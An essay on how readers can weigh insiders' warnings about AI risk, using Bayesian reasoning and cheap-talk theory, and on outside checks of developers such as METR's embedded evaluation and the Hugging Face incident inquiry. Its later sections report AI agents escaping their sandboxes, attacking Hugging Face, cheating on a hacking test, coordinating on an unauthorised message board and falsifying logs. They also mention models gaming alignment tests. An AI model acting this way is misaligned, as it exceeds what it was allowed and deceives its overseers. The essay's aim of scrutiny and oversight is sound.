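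The opposite mistake is to accept a claim because the speaker is an insider. Insiders know more, but that doesn't make them impartial. Mizrahi's *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias* cites evidence that experts are subject to "pretty much the same cognitive biases" as novices.

### Putting numbers on a warning

Bayes's rule gives a way to avoid both mistakes. It describes how much a new piece of evidence should change a belief:

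odds after the warning = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the chance that the speaker would give this warning if it were true, divided by the chance that he would give it if it were false.

Suppose outsiders think there is a 20 per cent chance that a new model has a dangerous ability, such as breaking into well-defended networks without help. The odds are therefore 1 to 4, or 0.25. An insider with nothing at stake would warn the public with probability 0.8 if the model had the ability and 0.1 if it didn't, so the likelihood ratio is 8. If he warns them, the odds rise to 0.25 × 8 = 2, which is a chance of about 67 per cent.

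The table compares him with two other insiders who have seen the same test.

| Speaker | Chance of warning if true | Chance of warning if false | Likelihood ratio | Belief after a warning | Belief after silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has no stake | 0.8 | 0.1 | 8 | 67% | 5% |
| Profits from warning | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 27% | 6% |
| Loses by warning | 0.3 | 0.02 | 15 | 79% | 15% |

When an insider profits from warning, the warning still raises the estimate a little, from 20 to 27 per cent. A stake can make a warning worthless as evidence, but it rarely makes it evidence of safety, because few people have a motive that would make them more likely to warn about a safe model than a dangerous one.

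These probabilities are guesses, and the most important one for the profiting insider is his 0.6 chance of raising a false alarm. If it were 0.3, his warning would raise the estimate to 43 per cent, and if it were 0.9, the estimate would stay at 20 per cent. People who argue about whether Anthropic hypes its models are arguing about this number. They could make progress by checking how often its past alarms were false, which is more useful than listing its shareholders again.

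The starting estimate matters too. If outsiders had begun at 1 per cent, a warning from the insider with no stake would have taken them only to about 7 per cent. The same person's word can therefore be enough to establish that a model is good at hacking and far from enough to establish that it will kill everyone. (A 7 per cent chance of catastrophe may still justify expensive precautions, but that is a question about what to do, not what to believe.)

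The last column gives the estimated chance that the model is dangerous if the claimant says nothing. Someone paid to reassure the public would probably keep quiet whether or not the model was dangerous, so his silence lowers the estimate only from 20 to 15 per cent. Silence from someone who profits from warnings is much better evidence of safety, because he would probably have warned of a real danger. If a developer that usually advertises its models' hacking skills doesn't mention a new model's, it may well have found them unimpressive.

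### Statements against interest

The third insider in the table makes a statement against interest, one that harms the person who makes it. He would give such a warning only 30 per cent of the time even if the danger were real, but he would almost never give a false one. American federal courts use similar reasoning. They generally exclude second-hand statements, but they make an exception when the speaker can't testify and the statement was so damaging to him that a reasonable person would have made it only if he believed it.

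HAWK's designers made a clear statement against interest when they confirmed that Anthropic's attack on their scheme worked. Most warnings about AI are harder to classify, because bad news can also benefit the person who delivers it. In his doctoral dissertation, Daylian Cain, who studies conflicts of interest, cites research finding that managers who disclose bad news about future earnings seem more credible, at least for a while. A developer that regularly admits to dangers may be accepting a small loss now for a reputation it can use later.

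A sacrifice is also much stronger evidence that the speaker is sincere than that he is right. Coxon's colleagues' experiments would have been no more reliable if he had given up more Anthropic shares. Suppose the developer's test detects 9 dangerous models out of 10 but raises a false alarm about 1 safe model in 10. A perfectly honest report of a positive result then has a likelihood ratio of 9, which raises the estimate from 20 to 69 per cent. A sacrifice by someone who knows only that result cannot raise the estimate further. The 79 per cent in the table therefore assumes a better test.

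### Ten colleagues and one test

Additional warnings from insiders add evidence only if they rest on separate tests. Suppose ten insiders with no stake each give a warning with a likelihood ratio of 8. If each tested the model separately, the combined ratio is 8 to the tenth power, or about a billion, and the danger is practically certain. If one of them ran the test and the other nine repeated what he told them, the ratio is still 8 and the estimate should stay at 67 per cent.

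The philosopher Alvin Goldman proves this in a paper on how laypeople can choose between experts. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, starts with a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. Learning that a follower agrees with the guru tells a listener nothing new, since the follower would have agreed anyway. In terms of Bayes's rule, a second speaker multiplies the first speaker's likelihood ratio by this fraction:

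chance that he agrees with the first speaker when the claim is true ÷ chance that he agrees with the first speaker when it is false

If the two chances are equal, the fraction is 1 and the second speaker adds no evidence. This can happen even if he isn't a slavish follower. He might repeat only 40 per cent of what the first speaker says, but if he is as likely to repeat a false claim as a true one, he is what Goldman calls a "non-discriminating reflector".

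A colleague's agreement adds support for a claim if he could have caught a mistake. Suppose he checks the records of the test and would endorse a true result 90 per cent of the time and a false one 45 per cent of the time. He is then twice as likely to endorse a true result as a false one, so his agreement raises the estimated probability that the result is true from 67 to 80 per cent. A second colleague who makes the same check adds much less, because he would probably miss the same errors.

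Hubinger, Marks and Coxon, who have all warned about AI, worked at Anthropic, where they presumably saw much of the same evidence and talked to many of the same people. Their three warnings should count for more than one, but for much less than three from people at separate companies who had run separate experiments. Coxon had also trained models at OpenAI, so his fear has at least a partly separate source. The same discount applies to sceptics who took from one another the view that language models are a dead end.

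The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that listeners should treat experts as independent unless they have evidence otherwise. Goldman disagreed, because people who work in the same field often share teachers, colleagues or authorities. Goldman's answer seems right for AI safety, a small field with a handful of large donors. But he also expects scientists to criticise one another, and when members of a field really do argue with one another, their agreement is some evidence for a claim.

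### Why interested speakers are vague

The likelihoods so far have been guesses about how people behave. Economists have also worked out what a calculating speaker would say and how a sensible listener should interpret it. The usual starting point is *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982), which sets out a mathematical model of "cheap talk". In the model, one person makes a claim about a fact that the listener can't check, and the listener then takes an action that affects them both.

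Suppose a developer knows how dangerous its model is on a scale from 0 to 100, and every score is equally likely beforehand. The public wants its level of precaution to match the score, but the developer wants that level to be 10 points higher, perhaps because alarm makes its product look powerful.

The developer can't credibly report the exact score. If the public believed exact numbers, a developer with a 50 would say 60. If the public learned to subtract 10, the developer would say 70, and so on. But the public can believe a cruder report:

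- "Low" means a score between 0 and 30, and the public responds with a precaution level of 15, the middle of that range.
- "High" means a score between 30 and 100, and the public responds with 65.

A developer with a score of exactly 30 wants a precaution level of 40. That is halfway between the response to "low" (15) and the response to "high" (65), so either word suits it equally. With a lower score it prefers the response to "low", and with a higher score it prefers the response to "high". It therefore has no reason to lie, and the public learns a little.

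The number of believable statements falls as the two sides' wishes move apart.

| Extra caution the developer wants | Most precise report the public can believe |
|---|---|
| None | The exact score |
| 5 points | 0–13, 13–47 or 47–100 |
| 10 points | 0–30 or 30–100 |
| 25 points or more | Nothing |

In the last row only "babbling" is left, the game theorists' word for talk that has no connection with the truth. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Cheap Talk* notes that babbling is also the most anyone can expect when the two sides' interests are directly opposed. (Crawford and Sobel's proof contained some mistakes, but Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) “Strategic Information Transmission*, supplied a correct version, and the theorem stands.)

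The bands are widest at the alarming end because this developer is inclined to exaggerate the danger, so "high" covers anything from a moderate problem to a disaster. If the developer instead wanted 10 points less caution, "low" would cover 0 to 70 and "high" only 70 to 100. A warning is therefore much more informative when it comes from someone who would rather reassure people, which agrees with the 79 per cent in the earlier table.

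The theory offers one explanation for why public warnings about AI so often use words like "could" and "serious". A vague warning may be the most that a speaker with a stake in the issue can get people to believe. But someone who doesn't know the answer will also be vague, so vagueness alone doesn't show that a speaker is self-interested.

As Cain points out, Crawford and Sobel's model assumes that the listener knows exactly what the speaker wants. Real audiences don't know this. The public can't simply subtract Anthropic's bias, for example, because it doesn't know whether the company would prefer people to be 10 points too worried or 10 points too calm, and that preference may differ between a Senate hearing and a share sale.

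### Silence about facts that a speaker could prove

Some statements can be checked later. A developer that publishes a test score can let others rerun the test, and a seller who misstates a diamond's weight can expect the buyer to weigh it. If speakers can hide facts but can't lie about them, listeners can infer much more from their silence.

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, gives the example of a box that holds up to 100 apples. Only the seller knows how many are inside, and he can't lie about it. If he says "at least six", a sensible buyer concludes there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said "at least seven" and got a better price. If he says nothing, the buyer should assume the box is empty. Since buyers assume the worst consistent with what he says, the seller does best by telling them the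 exact number.

Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reaches the same conclusion for a salesman facing a buyer or a regulated firm facing its regulator. The buyer adopts "extreme skepticism", and the salesman responds by disclosing everything. But this works only if the buyer can tell that the salesman is holding something back. Milgrom also considers a buyer who has time for only a few facts. The salesman then reports the most favourable ones, and the buyer should assume the rest are no better than the worst he has heard. If a developer runs 50 safety tests and announces 5 of the scores, readers should assume the other 45 were no better than the lowest of the 5.

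This reasoning partly supports the critics who noticed that Anthropic's System Card for Claude Mythos Preview had no false-positive rate. Reviewers had checked a sample of the findings, so Anthropic probably had at least a rough figure. Readers who saw only the card had some reason to suspect that the figure was unflattering.

A claimant's silence isn't a strong reason to assume that its evidence is bad, because silence has other explanations. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* considers a seller whose tests are sometimes inconclusive and a buyer who can't tell when that has happened. A seller with bad results can then stay silent and hope the buyer thinks the tests were inconclusive. Suppose half of all products are good, 70 per cent of tests give a clear answer, and sellers announce only good results. If a seller says nothing, the product has about a 23 per cent chance of being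 good. If every test gave a clear answer, that chance would be zero.

Grossman's argument also assumes that disclosure has no downside, but for AI the downside can be serious. A developer that proved its model's hacking ability by publishing working attacks on unpatched software would help criminals. So secrecy about an attack's details is weak evidence of anything, but it's much harder to think of a security reason for withholding the number of failed attempts.

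People are too forgiving of silence even in very simple settings. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021), volunteers played a game in which one player held private information and could choose whether to reveal it. Players revealed good news and withheld bad news, but many receivers were not suspicious enough when they heard nothing. The players who withheld bad news predicted this reaction fairly accurately, so keeping quiet was a sensible strategy.

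Jin and colleagues found that people receiving information were too trusting without repeated feedback. Buyers of apples get feedback every time they open a box, but readers of safety reports may wait years to learn what a developer left out, if they ever do. They therefore have little chance to learn how suspicious to be.

*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes a range from cheap talk, where people can lie freely, to provable disclosure, where they can't lie at all. Most claims about AI fall somewhere in between. A chief executive's forecast for 2030 is close to cheap talk, and a score on a public test is close to provable disclosure. Readers should therefore be most suspicious of false claims in a forecast and of omissions in a test report.

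### When a speaker admits the conflict

Speakers often disclose conflicts of interest, and ethics rules in medicine and finance commonly require it. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) found in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* that disclosure can make matters worse, even though it should help listeners judge how much to discount a claim.

Cain's dissertation describes the experiment, which involved 147 students at Carnegie Mellon University and six jars of coins worth between $10 and $30. Some students, the advisers, examined each jar closely and suggested its value. Others, the estimators, read an adviser's suggestion, saw the jar for about ten seconds from three feet away, and earned more for an accurate guess. One group of advisers also earned more when the estimator's guess was accurate. The other two groups earned more when the guess was too high, and in one of these, a note in bold type disclosed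 this to the estimators.

| | Adviser wants accuracy | Adviser wants a high guess, not disclosed | Adviser wants a high guess, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average advice | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Advice above the adviser's own private estimate | $0.82 | $3.32 | $7.10 |
| Average guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Average size of the estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |

The jars were worth $18.16 on average. When advisers knew that the note would reveal their conflict, they exaggerated more than twice as much. Estimators moved about $2.50 further from the advice, but the advice had gone up by $4, so their errors were larger. The average guess in the last column looks almost perfect only because the inflated advice happened to offset the students' tendency to undervalue the jars, and individual guesses were further off.

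*When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) examines two reasons why advisers might exaggerate after disclosing a conflict of interest. They may do so strategically, because they expect listeners to discount what they say. They may also feel morally licensed to exaggerate because the listener has been warned.

In other researchers' experiments, disclosure did reduce bias when listeners learned how good past advice had been, when they could punish bad advisers, or when professional norms required advisers to put clients first. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, reply that these experiments made it unrealistically obvious when an adviser was lying. They argue that outside the laboratory, biased advisers usually believe what they say, and nobody can prove otherwise. Cain has a stake in this dispute because he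 is defending his own earlier work, but this description fits AI forecasts closely.

None of these experiments involved AI, and students guessing at coins have less to lose than a company that publishes a forecast under its own name. Still, a chief executive doesn't make a warning more accurate by first admitting that he profits from AI. Readers may trust him more for his candour when they should be deciding how much to discount what he says.

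### Choosing between experts

Readers often face two people who both seem to know the subject and who contradict each other. Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that a layperson can use to choose between them:

- the arguments each expert gives, and how well each answers the other
- whether other experts agree
- what others think of their expertise, including their formal qualifications
- their interests and biases
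- their track records

The dispute over Mythos Preview's hacking ability is a useful test case because part of the answer is now known. A reader with no training in computer security might have seen only Anthropic's announcement, news reports that the model had found thousands of previously unknown flaws, and the blog flyingpenguin's charge that it was all marketing.

Goldman separates "esoteric" statements, which only experts can check, from "exoteric" ones, which anybody can. The blog's best points were exoteric, since anyone could search the System Card for a count of flaws and find none. But the reader couldn't judge whether the model's attacks were impressive. Goldman suggests laypeople can also watch which side answers the other's objections, though he warns a polished debater may look better informed than they are.

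Agreement among others would have helped little at first. Newspapers that repeated the figure of thousands had no way of checking it, so ten such articles were no better evidence than one. The government's interest was better evidence than the headlines, even though officials might have wanted the model just in case the claims were true. The National Security Agency, which has plenty of expertise in hacking, was already using it.

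Anthropic had much more money at stake than the blog. Goldman thinks a layperson may reasonably favour the expert with the smaller conflict of interest when the two are otherwise equal. He cites a study of cancer drugs in which 38 per cent of reports funded by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 per cent of those funded by drug companies. He worries more about biases that a whole field shares, because outsiders have trouble noticing a bias when the experts agree.

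Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence. Few people can predict a solar eclipse, but anyone can check whether one happens when predicted, so a layperson can recognise a good astronomer without learning astronomy. In April 2026 Anthropic's record was mixed, because Amodei's forecast about coding had been roughly right only for his own company. That was a reason to trust Anthropic more about its own models than about the world outside the company.

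This evidence would have led a careful reader to believe that Mythos Preview was unusually good at hacking and to reserve judgement about the thousands of flaws. Government tests soon confirmed the first claim but couldn't settle the second. Goldman's method worked well here, but this is only one case, and it is easy to apply a method well when the answer is already known.

Goldman calls the outlook for laypeople "decidedly mixed", since they often can't find out an expert's track record. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* is more pessimistic about whether people can get from doubt to a better justified judgement in this way. It also accepts that the obvious alternative, having novices settle the technical question themselves, is extremely unpromising. When the claim is about an unreleased model, novices usually can't do this at all.

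### Questions for any risk claim

Readers who don't want to estimate likelihood ratios can get most of the benefit by asking five questions. They work best in this order, because a claim that fails the first isn't definite enough for the others.

1. What exactly does the speaker claim? A model that "could" take over the internet, one that probably will, and one that has broken into a test network are three different claims, and they need different evidence.
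2. What would the speaker say if the claim were false? If the answer is "much the same thing", the statement should hardly change anyone's mind, however sincere it sounds.
3. What does it cost the speaker to say it? Lost money, friends and legal protection all count, minus whatever he gains in attention or credibility. A high cost is a reason to think he means it, and readers still need a separate reason to think he is right.
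4. What did the speaker leave out? Look for the figure that would have settled the matter, such as the number of failed attempts, and ask whether the speaker had it and could have published it safely.
5. Who else has looked? Count separate tests instead of separate voices, and give the most weight to people who could have discovered that the claim was wrong and would have been free to say so.

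## What can outsiders now check for themselves?

In 2026 outside evaluators worked for weeks inside Anthropic, and California began requiring developers to report serious accidents. Readers therefore have more places to look than a year ago to find out whether anyone has checked a developer's claim. The table lists the ways of checking, roughly from most to least dependent on the developer's word.

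| Means | Who chooses the question | Who sees the evidence | Who pays | Who can block publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own report | Developer | Developer | Developer | Developer |
| Outside test with limited access | Evaluator, within the access it gets | Evaluator, who sees mainly the model's answers | Donors or the developer | Depends on the contract; nobody, if the model is public |
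| Evaluator inside the company | Evaluator and developer together | Evaluator; the public sees what is left after redaction | Donors or the developer | At Anthropic, nobody, but the company can redact |
| Government institute | Institute | Officials | Taxpayers | The government, and the developer if its terms allow |
| Audit required by law | Legislators, then the auditor | Auditor | Usually the developer | Depends on the law |
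| Incident report required by law | Legislators | Officials | Developer | Officials, who may keep it confidential |
| Disclosure by an employee | Employee | Whoever the employee tells | Employee, in legal and career risk | Nobody, though secrecy agreements can deter it |

Incident reports don't fit neatly into this order because the developer writes them. But it does so under threat of a fine, and it can't report only the incidents that make it look good.

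### Tests from outside

A developer's report is more useful when outsiders can challenge it. METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, reviewed the part on AI automating AI research in Anthropic's February risk report. METR found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion and expected Anthropic to revise the public version.

Testing a model directly is better still, but outsiders usually need the developer's help. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 reports on models' abilities since March 2023. METR produced 12 in partnership with developers. The other three covered Chinese models from DeepSeek and the Qwen family, whose weights anyone can download. Outsiders can check open models most freely, but the starkest warnings mostly come from companies that keep their models closed.

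Even a partner has often seen only the finished model, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why this isn't enough: a model can do harm inside the company long before release, much of the risk depends on how the company monitors it, and the model may recognise that it is being tested. Apollo is an evaluator that wants to work inside companies, but the attack on Hugging Face supports its first point. OpenAI says the model mainly responsible was an internal research prototype that it never intended to release, so a pre-release test would not have covered it.

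Government institutes set their own tests, as Britain's AI Security Institute did when it built the network that OpenAI's Astra models broke into. But the institute has relied on developers' cooperation to see models before release. From August 2026, the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission demand access to general-purpose models, evaluate them and fine companies that refuse.

### METR at Anthropic

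In his September essay, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". They would check whether the company follows its safety rules, report incidents, and examine both how it trains its models and how the finished models behave.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had started. Six METR employees got company computers, a workspace, and access to internal tools on nearly the same terms as Anthropic's own risk team. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic can require METR to redact certain sensitive findings, but Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) emphasises that Anthropic cannot veto publication.

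METR published its first big assessment with high access on 5 November. The work began on 12 August, a month before Amodei's essay, and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. Anthropic paid METR nothing but let it use Claude for free. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) points out that METR still lacked unrestricted access to internal systems and unreleased models.

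METR estimated that Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The estimate fell to 1.4 times when METR included other developers' models. The difference may be because Anthropic's older scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to the tests. METR guessed that AI's help in building the models was responsible for about 80 per cent of the current speed-up.

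This corrected an impression that Anthropic had given. In August the company told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the same document added that it "seems plausible we do exceed this factor". From figures in the private version, METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. The public sentence was defensible, but a reader would probably not have guessed that the indicator was within 1.5 per cent of 2.

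METR also disagreed with part of Anthropic's August risk assessment. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepts that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but says it is plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

Readers can't examine most of the evidence for these conclusions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other developers. That reason is believable, but it would also be convenient if some of the evidence were embarrassing. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material.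 It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

These terms were better than those of an exercise with several developers earlier in the year. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) says that any company could have withdrawn partway through, for any reason. METR mentioned redactions only when it judged them highly relevant, and some interesting supporting details were removed without a note.

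The company's lack of a veto matters more than its redactions. Suppose an evaluator completes ten assessments and three are damning. If the company can veto reports, the public sees seven good ones and may never learn that the other three exist. If it can only redact them, the public still sees all ten verdicts, with gaps in the evidence. Readers then have to trust METR, which has no shares to sell, to interpret the evidence they can't see.

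### Are the evaluators like bank supervisors?

Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside large banks. The comparison holds for access, because both see internal records and talk to staff while decisions are still being made.

American bank examiners have much stronger authority than METR. Congress gives the examiners their powers, so a bank can't dismiss them. They can demand its records, and their agencies can order it to change its practices, fine it and remove its executives. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objects that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. Anthropic published its terms a month later, and they didn't change this.

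METR's team at Anthropic is also small. Its six people may do excellent work, but they can look at only a few questions at a time. Even a much larger team may not prevent serious failures. In 2012 the main regulator of national banks had about 65 examiners on site at JPMorgan Chase, and the bank still lost more than $6 billion that year on trades by its London office.

METR publishes its findings, whereas bank supervisors keep most of their findings about individual banks secret, partly to avoid causing a panic. METR may therefore be more useful to a member of the public who wants to know whether a claim is true, though a supervisor is far better at stopping a company that is about to do something reckless.

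The comparison fits the law that Amodei asked for in November much better than Anthropic's present arrangement. METR's older post *Clarifying METR's auditing role* says that METR "has not intended to claim to have audited anything" or to be providing meaningful oversight.

### The investigation of the Hugging Face attack

OpenAI let outsiders examine a failure that had already embarrassed it. Two METR employees, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent a total of six days at OpenAI, according to beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They focused on what the agents did between 7 and 13 July. METR reported that, except where it noted otherwise, OpenAI had redacted nothing important to METR's conclusions.

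Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports that investigators put the number of agents involved in the attack at about 700. People had previously believed it was one or two. Some 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board.

The investigators also worked out what the agents were trying to do. OpenAI had been running the agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability, in separate sandboxes (closed environments meant to keep them apart). Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reports that within four hours the agents had found a way to cheat on any task in the test. They then spent days trying to trick the scoring program into accepting the cheats, and some attempts involved tampering with logs. A count of stolen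 files would not have revealed the agents' goal, which matters for predicting whether other models will behave the same way.

Log tampering is also a problem for investigators. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* reports that 7 per cent of the transcripts examined were spoofed. An investigator who relies on an AI system's records of its own behaviour may be reading records that the system has falsified.

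The investigators faced limits they couldn't remove. OpenAI defined which week counted as the incident, and six days is a short time to read 70,000 messages. OpenAI published its own technical report on the same day, after hiring the security firm CrowdStrike to help validate its main findings. Forlini (2026) notes in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that the company still did not disclose some matters.

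On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with the assessors METR, Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but thinks the terms fall short of Altman's September pledge to match Anthropic's employee-level access. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable.

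Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say that it declined. This rule could prevent honest mistakes about a casual remark. It could also prevent Apollo from publishing the kind of private doubt that Coxon described, since a company is unlikely to formally confirm that its senior staff are frightened.

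### What the law adds

No American law requires the arrangements at Anthropic and OpenAI, and the White House accord, signed in September, is also voluntary. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls aren't due until 31 January, so some auditors may start before they have a common standard to apply.

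The yearly audits under Illinois's SB 315 won't begin until 2028. If Anthropic keeps up the pace METR estimated, by then its models will have made more progress than they would have in two years at the old rate.

Laws on incident reports are further along. Since January, California's SB 53 has required developers to report incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, developers must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. New York's 72-hour deadline takes effect on 1 January 2027. The public won't see most of what companies report in California, because the state exempts the reports from its public records law. It will publish anonymised yearly summaries from 2027.

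California's definition of an incident is also fairly narrow. It covers a loss of control that causes death or injury. It also covers a model deceiving its developer to get round controls, but only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe and happened outside a test designed to provoke it. The Hugging Face attack injured nobody and grew out of a hacking test, so lawyers could argue about whether OpenAI had to report it. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes a broader proposal, under which companies would log every case of agents defying their developers' or users' intentions and open the worst ones to deeper investigation.

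Employees can reveal things that no regulator or evaluator thought to ask about. SB 53 protects staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents. They can report a specific and substantial danger to the state attorney general, federal authorities or someone in the company with the power to act, and large developers must give them an anonymous internal channel. The law doesn't protect a post on X. Coxon trained models, so the law might not have protected him even if he had written to the attorney general instead.

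Anthropic's listing gives its staff another way to report concerns. Federal law protects employees of listed companies who report suspected fraud against shareholders. The Securities and Exchange Commission also pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the money it collects when penalties exceed $1 million. These rules could lead staff to expose a false statement in a prospectus, but the reward also gives the whistleblower a financial stake in being believed. An employee who sincerely fears extinction wouldn't qualify unless the company had misled investors about that risk.

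### How independent are the evaluators?

METR takes no payment for its assessments, though it accepts access and free use of models. It announced in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, so it can easily do without developers' fees, but it still needs their access. An evaluator that expects to lose access after a harsh report has a reason to soften its criticism, and readers would have trouble noticing if it did. METR did disclose publicly that Anthropic had redacted most of the key evidence, which suggests that it isn't very timid.

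Personal ties may be a bigger problem than money. Gyges quotes METR's admission that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties to a client would probably have to withdraw from the audit.

People also move between these organisations. METR grew out of the research centre that Paul Christiano founded after he left OpenAI. Cotra used to work on AI grants at what is now Coefficient Giving, which funds Greenblatt's employer, Redwood. Holden Karnofsky, her former boss at Coefficient Giving, led the rewrite of Anthropic's scaling policy. People this closely connected may share blind spots, though none of this suggests that anyone slanted a finding.

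Evaluators from outside this circle have different conflicts of interest. Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they assess or depend on it. It has also engaged Accenture, a consulting firm that formed a business group in December 2025 to help companies use Claude. Accenture is far too large to depend on Anthropic, but it gains if its clients trust Claude. Anthropic is also in early talks with Hugging Face, whose co-founder Thomas Wolf signed the statement calling Anthropic unsafe, so it isn't considering only supporters. At OpenAI, Goodfire will report mainly to the company's own researchers, and Mowshowitz relays a press report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion.

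Using several evaluators with different funders and friends, and letting them repeat one another's tests, is a better safeguard than requiring evaluators to have no connection with the industry. That requirement would exclude many of the people who understand the models. EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's head of policy, similarly said that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access.

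### Which claims can anyone check?

Outsiders with enough skill can check some claims without special access. They can rerun a test on a public model, if the developer hasn't changed the model since the original test, or work through a published attack such as the one on HAWK. Readers without the skill can wait for a check by someone who has it and wants to prove the company wrong.

For a second group of claims, the public depends on an evaluator with access. These claims cover what an unreleased model can do, how fast a company's models are improving, what happened during an accident, and whether a company followed its own safety rules. Outsiders have now checked examples of the first three at leading developers. They could check more if companies stated their claims precisely. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that developers publish specific safety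 claims for evaluators to confirm or refute. OpenAI has agreed to let Apollo assess four such claims, including that its models have not tried to subvert the company's controls during internal use.

Nobody can yet verify that an advanced model is safe from loss of control, so an auditor who certified one as safe in 2026 would be giving an opinion. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that talk of "auditing" is premature because there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful system would try to escape human control. A model that scores well on alignment tests may have learned only to do well on those tests. Cotra, who was writing in a personal capacity, works for the leading evaluator and still doubts that evaluators can yet do what politicians want from them.

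Forecasts are even harder to check. METR's finding that Anthropic doubled its pace supports Amodei's statement that AI development has sped up. It doesn't show that the pace will last, although Lorica reports that METR saw no obvious bottleneck in the next year. Evaluators could test the next model's hacking ability on the day it finishes training and still not know whether Amodei's botnet prediction was right. Hubinger's 10 per cent chance of extinction is harder to check than either, because it leaves a 90 per cent chance that the world survives the decade, so survival wouldn't prove him wrong.
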